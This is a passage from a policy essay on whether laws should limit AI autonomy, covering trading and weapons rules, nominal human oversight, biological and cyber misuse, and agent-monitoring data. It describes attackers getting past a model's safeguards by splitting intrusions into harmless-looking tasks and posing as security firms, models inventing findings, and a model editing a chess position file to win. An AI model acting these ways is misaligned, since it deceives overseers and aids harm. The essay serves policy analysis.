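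Organizations sometimes find it more useful to deny that a human was involved. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defense because an organization that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the result. A company can thus have reason to say that a human made a decision when automation would trigger a legal duty, but to describe the same process as automated when someone is looking for a person to blame.

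### Algorithmic trading

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has one of the broadest autonomy triggers in force. Its rules on algorithmic trading apply when a computer algorithm determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, "with limited or no human intervention". More detailed EU rules treat human intervention as limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. A trader who chooses what to buy but leaves the timing to an algorithm is therefore engaged in algorithmic trading.

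Firms that trade this way must notify their regulator, test their algorithms and monitor trading in real time. They must also have automatic checks that block orders of an unusual price or size before they reach the market, and a "kill" function that cancels all outstanding orders at once. The rules don't require a person to approve each order, which would be impossible at the speed of modern markets.

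These automatic checks apply no matter how attentive the trader is. They helped in 2022, when a Citigroup trader in London mistyped an order and dismissed a pop-up with 711 warnings. The bank's systems blocked part of the order, but the bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the rest.

The trigger doesn't cover software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, as long as the trader doesn't use an algorithm to carry out the trade. A hundred traders who follow the same faulty recommendation could move a market together, even though each places orders by hand.

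High-frequency trading is a narrower category that also depends on speed. It covers systems that trade without human intervention in individual orders, use infrastructure built to minimize delay, and send large numbers of messages. One threshold is an average of at least two messages per second in a single financial instrument on a trading venue. Regulators can easily check this threshold because the venue keeps the records, but firms can also easily stay just below it.

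The trading rule seems harder to escape by adding a token human than California's permit rule or Article 22. Its definition can be broad because the firms it covers can keep trading if they install the required controls. If a law capped autonomy using an equally broad definition, it would stop most modern trading.

### Autonomous weapons

The US military's rule comes closest to a limit on autonomy, because a weapon that fails its review cannot go ahead. Under the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

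Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the military puts it into service. They review its testing and legality, and check whether commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will finish an attack within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If the weapon can't do this, it must stop the attack or get more input from its operator.

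US policy on autonomous weapons neither bans fully autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", though news reports have sometimes said it does. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains elsewhere that a person can satisfy the policy's requirement for human judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

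Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment as targets and not people.
- Supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment.
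- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming.

Most of these exemptions are reasonable. A ship's crew can't approve every shot at a dozen incoming missiles, and a mistaken shot at a missile is less likely to kill a civilian than one at a person. The exemptions show that the Pentagon judges danger not only by autonomy but also by the target, the kind of force and whether someone can intervene.

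The first exemption lets developers avoid review by keeping a human in the process. The exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, even if the weapon could do more. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* observes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Its example is Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out an entire mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack.

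This human can be a real safeguard, because an operator who decides on one target at a time may think hard about each one. But a change of orders or settings can remove that safeguard, as when a programmer turns off a coding agent's requests for approval. The directive partly guards against this by requiring commanders to get specific approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions.

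The phrase "selected by an operator" can also be read broadly. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a general class, such as one model of tank, is not. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the commander has still selected the targets.

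Other gaps are deliberate. The directive excludes mines, unarmed vehicles and all "cyberspace capabilities", so a military AI agent that broke into a power grid without supervision would need no review under it. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

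Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision of the rule added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the review, but no major new limits. According to AGORA's summary of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, Congress must now be notified of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, as part of a policy to speed up military use of AI. The same month, a Senate committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft spells out what human judgment requires, including operator supervision,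 ways to intervene and records of how the system selects targets. It would also set up a database of failures and near misses. But the office that would have to make sure the weapons work as expected faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

### Humans in name only

In each of these fields, some organizations can avoid a rule by having a human do part of the task. The driver of a Level 2 car watches the road, a loan officer confirms a refusal, a trader places an order by hand, and a drone operator approves a target. Lawmakers usually want that person to exercise judgment, but the organization may only need them to be present, and an inattentive person costs it less because they don't slow the machine down.

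An employer can start with a real reviewer and end up with a nominal one without planning to evade the law. Reed and colleagues warn that people who are supposed to make the final decision may come to rubber-stamp an AI system's suggestions. Many of Tesla's drivers stopped paying attention even though their own lives were at stake.

They also point out that the way regulators assign responsibility gives companies a reason not to monitor their AI systems closely. Close monitoring produces evidence of problems that a company may then have to act on, and without that evidence the company can plead ignorance. Requiring detailed records of human review could make this worse if regulators used the records only to punish. Legal protection for companies that report and fix problems promptly would help.

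The better rules reduce what a company can gain by adding a person who oversees the system in name only. MiFID II applies based on what the machine decides, the SCHUFA ruling depends on who affects the outcome, and the US crash-reporting order also covers supervised systems. Each approach could be adapted to AI agents. For example, a law could require incident reports and an emergency stop for every agent that can spend money or run code, whether or not a person approves its steps. A company could not then avoid these requirements by adding an approval button.

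A strict ceiling on autonomy would give companies a stronger incentive to add human oversight in name only. A carmaker that stays at Level 2 avoids California's permit rules, but an AI company would gain far more by having a human click "approve" if it could not otherwise sell its agent at all. The regulator would then have to find out how carefully people at thousands of customers' offices were reviewing the agent's work.

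### How far the lessons reach

Evidence about token humans probably applies well to catastrophic risks. The incentive to use them comes from the rule and the cost of supervision, and neither depends on how bad the worst outcome is. People may supervise even worse when the harm is extremely rare, because they can go a whole career without seeing an alarm that matters.

Regulators have been able to correct mistakes under existing laws, but this approach is poorly suited to preventing catastrophes. California could suspend Cruise's permits after one pedestrian was injured, and the US road regulator learned from hundreds of crashes that Tesla's controls were too weak. The EU's rules on automated decisions had applied for more than five years before the SCHUFA ruling settled how they treat credit scores. This pace is tolerable when each error harms one person or a few. With a rule meant to prevent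 a catastrophe, regulators might have no chance to correct a mistake before the catastrophe happens, unless they could learn enough from near misses such as the 2026 intrusions into real companies' networks.

Liability also works less well as the harm grows. An insurer can pay for a crash and recover the money from a carmaker, but no company could pay for the deaths of millions of people. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company little extra reason to prevent a disaster whose damages would be several times what it could pay. Moving liability from users to developers could still make developers more careful about smaller harms, and some of that care might prevent larger ones.

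The older laws also have the advantage of covering a familiar task, driving, so regulators can compare a car with a competent human driver. Reed and colleagues note that rules for self-driving vehicles and similar physical systems tend to rely on testing and certification before use, but that these are so specific to each activity that general conclusions are hard to draw. A general-purpose agent might write a sales report and then reconfigure a company's network, and testing it on the first task would reveal little about the second.

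The military directive is mainly meant to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon attacks something its commanders did not mean to attack. Although it covers machines that kill, it was not designed for a system that deceives its operators or works against them. It also excludes cyber operations, the field in which AI agents have so far caused the most concern about control.

The Senate committee's draft would address one catastrophic danger more directly by prohibiting the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Nobody would need to measure how autonomous a system is, because the rule reserves one particular action for people. But it would not stop AI from choosing the targets, and the person making the final decision might have only minutes to judge a plan that a machine had prepared. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would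 ban the use of AI to choose targets.

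## Catastrophic misuse of systems with little autonomy

Reserving an action for a person, as the Senate committee's draft would do with nuclear launches, is a safeguard only if that person doesn't want the catastrophe. If a chatbot correctly tells someone planning an attack how to make a dangerous virus, that person still chooses the goal, plans the attack and does the laboratory work.

No autonomy limit would catch this. Osogami's rule counts actions with outside effects, and an answer on a screen is one at most. A lower limit wouldn't help, because a system that isn't allowed to answer questions is useless to everyone. Requiring the user's approval wouldn't help either, since the user is the attacker. The same is true of a program that returns the design of a poison or a flaw in a bank's encryption.

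The seriousness of the objection depends on how much a single output can contribute to a catastrophe and whether the person who receives it can do the rest.

### When people do the planning

Carlsmith's argument is about systems that combine advanced capability with planning and an understanding of power. A catastrophe might not require a system with all three, because a person can supply the planning and strategic judgment while the system supplies only skill at difficult tasks.

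In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In an altered version, the machine is very good at optimizing production but has no strategy of its own. Someone who wants power writes its plans step by step, guides it through decisions that need judgment, hides it from the authorities and runs more copies of it as the scheme succeeds. Everyone else ends up as powerless as in the original story.

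A more realistic example is an intelligence agency with an AI system that is superb at hacking, persuasion and analysis but never sets its own goals. Officers would decide when to attack, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures. Governments and companies already make long-range plans and compete for power, so they would not need an AI system that does either.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a better precedent for catastrophe without machine planning than for catastrophe without autonomy. It had no understanding of what it was doing, and the people behind it spent years on planning and intelligence. But once released, it spread between computers, identified the right equipment and damaged it without anyone approving the individual steps. The intelligence agency's system might also do a great deal alone between one officer's decision and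 the next. The chatbot that gives a single answer is a clearer example of misuse that an autonomy limit would not prevent.

A person and a machine working together may have all of Carlsmith's properties, and so already be covered by his argument, but it still matters to a government which of them does the planning. Police can investigate and arrest a person. People who direct an AI system have to communicate with it and with each other, which may leave evidence. People's limited attention also restricts how many systems they can direct, which is some comfort about misuse, but only while the systems need directing.

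People could already misuse nuclear weapons and pathogens, but AI systems are useful for a much wider range of harmful projects, and they keep improving. The most important difference seems to be that they are easy to copy. Building a second nuclear weapon takes more scarce material, whereas anyone with a copy of a model needs only enough computing power to run it.

Another reply is that technical work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, would also prevent misuse. It might, if developers trained their systems to refuse harmful requests and users could not get around the refusals. But a system that simply does what its user wants would not stop a user who wants to commit a massacre. Misuse also requires a less capable system than an AI takeover does, so it could become possible before anyone has solved alignment.

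That argument from timing was stronger when models could do difficult tasks but could not work alone for long. If capable tools had arrived many years before capable agents, governments could have dealt with misuse first. By 2026, agents could complete tasks that take a person a week, and some had broken into real companies' networks. The dangers of misuse and loss of control now seem to be arriving together. Evidence that people could misuse an obedient system is also not evidence against loss of control, and a legislature may have to worry about both.

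There is some doubt about how bad misuse could get. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* says the most discussed scenarios are unusually destructive wars and expansionist, stable totalitarianism. A dictatorship that could never fall would permanently take away power over the future from everyone except, perhaps, one person or a small group. But the threshold is lower for a law meant to prevent mass death. An engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people would meet it even if humanity recovered.

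### Toxic molecules and DNA orders

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes an early demonstration of this kind of misuse. A team took a drug-design program that normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic and made it seek them out. In under six hours, it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that became a computational proof.

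Nobody made or tested the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of cancer drug research, points out that the study showed how easily someone could redirect the program, not how poisonous any particular molecule would be. An attacker would still have to work out how to make one of the candidates, survive making it, and deliver it.

Even so, the case fits the objection well. The program ran for hours without supervision, so in one sense it was quite autonomous, but it could only add entries to a list. A limit on actions with outside effects would not have restricted it, because it took no such actions. A law about general-purpose agents would not have covered it either, because it was a narrow system.

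At a later step, a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested the gene for something dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past this software. They generated about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The software flagged nearly all the originals but missed many of the altered versions.

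The researchers then worked with the industry to fix the problem before publishing. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work on a patch, which was distributed to DNA synthesis companies worldwide. The patched software still missed about 3% of variants. This study, too, was entirely computational, so it is unclear how many of the altered proteins would still have been harmful.

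The fix did not depend on autonomy, because screening software checks what a customer has ordered regardless of whether a person or an agent placed the order, or how many steps the design took. It also works when no one controls the design software, which is often the case. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

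### Whether AI helps novices

A dangerous design is of little use to someone who can't carry it out. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do with AI than with other resources, such as a search engine. Early trials found little uplift. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement that was not statistically significant, and a RAND Corporation exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. Both used models that are now more than three years old.

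*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of what novices can do in a real laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters turned off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

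Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on intermediate steps, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

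AI may still make a difference in the laboratory. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Models have also improved greatly since mid-2025. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would need to obtain without attracting attention.

Trials of work on a computer have had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets relevant to biological weapons, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. Most participants (89.6%) said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite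 the models' safeguards.

The AI models often scored higher by themselves than the novices who were using them. They needed little autonomy to do this on the question-and-answer sets, where the researchers gave each model a question and recorded its answer. An autonomy limit would have left those scores unchanged, so they are some of the best evidence for the objection.

However, a model's good answers don't always help people make better plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with limited scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, each meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group used a search engine, another used an AI model from the start, and a third made a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day.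 Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Plans made with AI sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks.

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about whether it beats the models people already have than whether it beats a search engine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November trial that compared an early version of the Beam model with an existing model, Kimi K3. Ten novices used each model to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with no laboratory work. The results were not statistically significant, and twenty people are too few to establish much either way.

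Taken together, the trials suggest that AI helps novices much more with tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. This limits misuse for now, though not everyone thinks the limit is a strong one. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that people have overstated the importance of hands-on skill, and that current models can accurately guide someone through recreating a known virus. They also note that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with experiments to confirm that it works.

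Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because they are the largest group of potential attackers but the least able to cause a catastrophe. A state weapons program already has specialists and laboratories, so AI might add proportionally less, but Chan and colleagues point out that even a modest improvement could matter more there. An insider at a legitimate laboratory could bypass many of the checks that would stop an outsider. None of the novice trials measures how much AI would help a state program or an insider.

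Automation could eventually remove the physical barrier too. In three experiments that Chan and colleagues describe, a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following instructions that an OpenAI model had written. A person who can't do delicate work by hand could use such a robot if they could get access to one. The AI system would then be carrying out the attack as well as advising on it, and its autonomy would begin to matter. The main reply to the objection in biology is that physical work is difficult, and this reply depends partly on keeping AI systems from doing that work unsupervised.

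### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography lacks this kind of bottleneck. Someone who learns of a weakness in an encryption method may need a lot of computing power to exploit it, but not manual skill or a supply of controlled materials.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company, working separately, to discover weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics behind the methods and "have always existed". The companies told the US government before the announcement, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the discoveries prompted a National Security Agency warning a few days earlier.

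The danger comes from knowledge of the weaknesses. A criminal, a spy agency or an autonomous agent that obtained a description of them could use it with ordinary software, and nobody could withdraw the description once it was public. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They are also moving their own systems, by the middle of 2027, to newer standards that rely on different mathematics. Limiting how many steps a model may take would not protect the vulnerable systems from a person who already knew the method.

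This is not yet a catastrophe, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. Even a complete break of a common encryption method would first lead to stolen data and fraud. It could cause mass death if it let attackers take over something like a power grid, but they would still have to complete several difficult steps.

Autonomy may also have mattered in discovering the weaknesses. The companies haven't published how much the models did alone, but Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two earlier attacks in detail. One cut in half the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. A group of AI agents found it in about 60 hours, with occasional nontechnical guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. The other made the best known attack on a deliberately weakened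 version of AES, a very widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. Neither affects systems in use, and each cost about $100,000 to develop.

In three days of work on the AES attack, the researcher sent only three substantive messages, mostly urging the model to look for something new and difficult. Two researchers then needed almost a month to become confident that the result was correct. It seems unlikely that the same discovery would have been made nearly as quickly if a person had to approve each step.

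An autonomy limit on the research might therefore have slowed the discovery, but it probably wouldn't have prevented it, because the person giving approval would have been a researcher who wanted the attack to work and, in these cases, lacked the expertise to judge most of the steps. A rule that counts only actions with outside effects would have restricted the HAWK work even less, since that work took place in a sandbox. There are also good reasons to want such research, because defenders can replace a weak method only if they find out about it, preferably before an attacker does.

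### What autonomy adds to an attack

Computer intrusions are the best evidence that autonomy makes misuse worse. In 2025, Anthropic stopped a large-scale espionage campaign by a group that it believes the Chinese state sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. The operators broke the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless, and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms.

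Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic gives two examples of how the operators and the model divided their time.

| Part of the operation | Claude's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting data from a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

At the midpoints of these ranges, an operator gave about one minute of attention for every 20 to 25 minutes of work by Claude. At that ratio, one person could in principle have kept about 20 intrusions going at once. Claude also worked far faster than a person could, performing several operations per second during peak activity.

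The real advantage was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The operators also kept the important decisions for themselves. They approved the move from scouting a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of data to take. On Feng and colleagues' scale, this would put Claude at about level 4, where an agent asks for approval before consequential actions. Many proposals for human oversight recommend this sort of checkpoint, but in this campaign the people giving approval were the spies themselves.

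Attackers have since reduced human involvement further. In November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI carried out from beginning to end. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers' system monitors widely used software for newly repaired flaws, works out how to exploit them and attacks targets that have not yet installed the repair. The stolen data appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education websites. Google says the tools are fast but leave a lot of evidence.

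Other incidents suggest the Google case isn't isolated. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a team of agents to steal thousands of login details in that time. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports the country's first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. These numbers are too small to show how much more often agents succeed than human hackers do. Google also counted 22 attacks in August 2026 that used previously unknown flaws, up from an average of eight a month in 2025, but it's unclear how much of the increase came from autonomy.

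Autonomy doesn't matter equally for every kind of misuse. If an attacker makes *n* attempts, each with a chance *p* of success and causing damage *D* when it succeeds, the expected damage is:

*E* = *n* × *p* × *D*

Autonomy mainly raises the number of attempts (*n*), because one person can run more of them. A more capable model mainly raises each attempt's chance of success (*p*) and the damage a success does (*D*), by giving better answers or finding more serious weaknesses. In hacking, *n* can grow very quickly, since an extra attempt takes little more than computing time. In biology, each attempt needs materials and laboratory work, which autonomy can't yet multiply as easily. But a single success might be enough to start a pandemic, so a rise in *p* from one in 10,000 to one in 100 could be disastrous even if the attacker tries only once.

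The formula leaves out that autonomy could let a lone attacker carry out many attacks at once. A thousand simultaneous attacks on power companies might be a catastrophe, because each company would normally rely on its neighbors for help, whereas a thousand separate password thefts would not be, however much they cost in total. A lone attacker could not direct that many intrusions by hand. Autonomy could therefore make a catastrophe possible with a skill that would otherwise lead only to ordinary crimes, without making the model any better at breaking into a single network.

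Autonomy can also raise *p*. Chan and colleagues note that the scaffold around a model can make the system more capable than the model alone. In some tests, the scaffold also produced help that the model would have refused to give directly. Limiting autonomy would remove part of that advantage, but a patient user could recreate the rest by asking one question at a time.

### Whether a limit would stop an attacker

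People planning a massacre will not seek approval to use an autonomous system, but they may depend on a company that has to obey the law, as the spies depended on Anthropic. If the law made Anthropic pause Claude after every ten actions until someone clicked to continue, then at two actions per second each intrusion would need a click every five seconds. One operator could no longer run 20 intrusions at once. This would be a useful obstacle, provided the company could verify that a person was clicking, since the attacker could otherwise write a short program to do it.

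Attackers can avoid this obstacle by running the model on their own computers. The system Google described used locally hosted models alongside commercial ones, and no outside company can pause a local model to ask for approval. A limit on autonomy would then slow attackers less than it slows law-abiding users, including security teams trying to repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

Because of this objection, a law that aims to prevent every kind of AI catastrophe can't regulate on the basis of autonomy alone. A law that did would treat a model that gives a poisoner expert instructions as low-risk if the model stopped after each answer, wherever the law set the limit on autonomy. A law aimed only at loss of control could still use autonomy as its sole variable if other rules, such as DNA screening or thresholds for dangerous capabilities, dealt with misuse.

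The objection is much weaker against using autonomy as one variable among several. How much protection an autonomy limit would add depends on the kind of misuse. It would add little against biological weapons today, when the main obstacles are knowledge and laboratory skill, though it could add more if automated laboratories became easy to access. It could already add some protection against attacks on computer networks, at least where attackers rely on commercial models. The evidence that AI systems are replacing human labor is strongest for network attacks, and a single attacker's limited time used to be a real protection against them.

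## Autonomous systems with little power to cause catastrophe

An autonomy limit can also needlessly restrict systems that act alone but couldn't cause a catastrophe. Such a system may have few actions available or be unable to plan beyond its own task. It may be able to affect only a few people or machines before someone stops it, or it may do only things that people can undo. A system with all these properties needs little supervision, though few useful systems have all of them.

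### A chess program

A chess program that plays online around the clock is highly autonomous. Nobody approves its moves, and it may play thousands of games a day. It also plans, often further ahead than a human player can. It searches through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own replies to those, then picks the move that should lead to the best position.

The program is safe because its plans are only about the board, and its worst mistake loses a game that the players can follow with another. A typical position offers a few dozen legal moves, and none of them sends an email or copies the program to another computer. Its model of the world contains pieces and squares, but not the company that runs it or the server's power switch, so it lacks what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. A power cut would make it lose the game, but it cannot represent that fact or act on it.

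These limits come from the program, not from chess. Suppose a company gives a general-purpose model a command line and tells it to beat a strong opponent. The model might find the file that stores the position and edit it. Both systems play chess without supervision, but the general-purpose model can do anything the command line allows.

### A driverless taxi

A driverless taxi is more dangerous than a chess program because it can kill people. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The figures cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026.

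| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo did this analysis itself and raised the injury rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three-quarters. IIHS, a research institute that insurers fund, independently found 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

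The record provides little evidence about freeways, where the cars have had trouble, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes them. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, California, on November 5. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had done the same in May after similar incidents, but its corrections didn't solve the problem. The company says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

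Waymo still tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, and its driverless cars still drive on city streets. The response therefore reduced autonomy only where there was evidence of a hazard.

The construction incident also suggests that cars running the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas people tend to make mistakes independently. A bad update could cause many crashes in a day, and an attacker who took over the whole fleet could cause more. But each car can hit only what is near it, and it can't build more cars or spread its software to other companies' vehicles. Waymo can also take the fleet off the road. Since a fatal crash can't be undone, the main safeguard against catastrophe is the taxis' limited reach.

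### A million actions by general-purpose agents

Chess programs and self-driving taxis are narrow systems, but Anthropic's February 2026 study covers agents that do more varied work using its general-purpose model, Claude. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) that its customers' software made through its public interface.

Anthropic had Claude score each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and a 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and high autonomy that it was operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores. These are some of the clusters with the highest average risk or autonomy:

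| Actions in the cluster | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords and gaining extra privileges in security exercises | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Planting hidden code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Routine checks of a system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Responding to fires and giving fire safety information | 5.2 | 3.6 |
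| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The chemical containers show that an action can be risky without much autonomy. An agent that follows instructions closely can still drop a container of sodium, which reacts violently with water. The hidden code supports the other side, because it was the riskiest cluster in the list and also one of the most autonomous. Anthropic thinks many of the actions in such clusters were security tests, not real thefts. Anthropic chose the clusters in the list for their extreme scores, so the list can't show how closely risk and autonomy are related overall. In its plot of all the clusters, Anthropic describes the region where both scores are high as "sparsely populated but not empty".

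Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, so an irreversible action isn't necessarily dangerous. About 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

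People were also less involved in harder work. They had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws without direction. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### From approving to monitoring

In the study's Claude Code data, people moved from approving each step to watching and interrupting. Half of the agent's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

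The agent also contributes to supervision by stopping to ask questions. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

People can stop approving each step and still choose the goal. In its June 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

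Monitoring suits software because programmers can usually test new code before releasing it and restore the old version if it fails. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise this way. But someone watching an agent move a container of sodium may not notice a mistake until the container is falling. Monitoring works if people can intervene in time or repair the damage afterward, so a system's reach and the reversibility of its actions affect how much autonomy is safe as well as how bad a failure would be.

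### What the scores leave out

The scores are rough. Claude assigned them without fixed criteria for each number, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, although they checked the method against internal data where they could. Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements.

They are even less informative about catastrophic risk, because the scale ends at substantial harm. The study also omits clusters with too few contributing customers, and a rare, extremely dangerous use of AI could easily be in one of them. Finally, Claude scored each action separately, so a plan made of a thousand harmless-looking steps, which is what worries Osogami, would appear as a thousand low scores.

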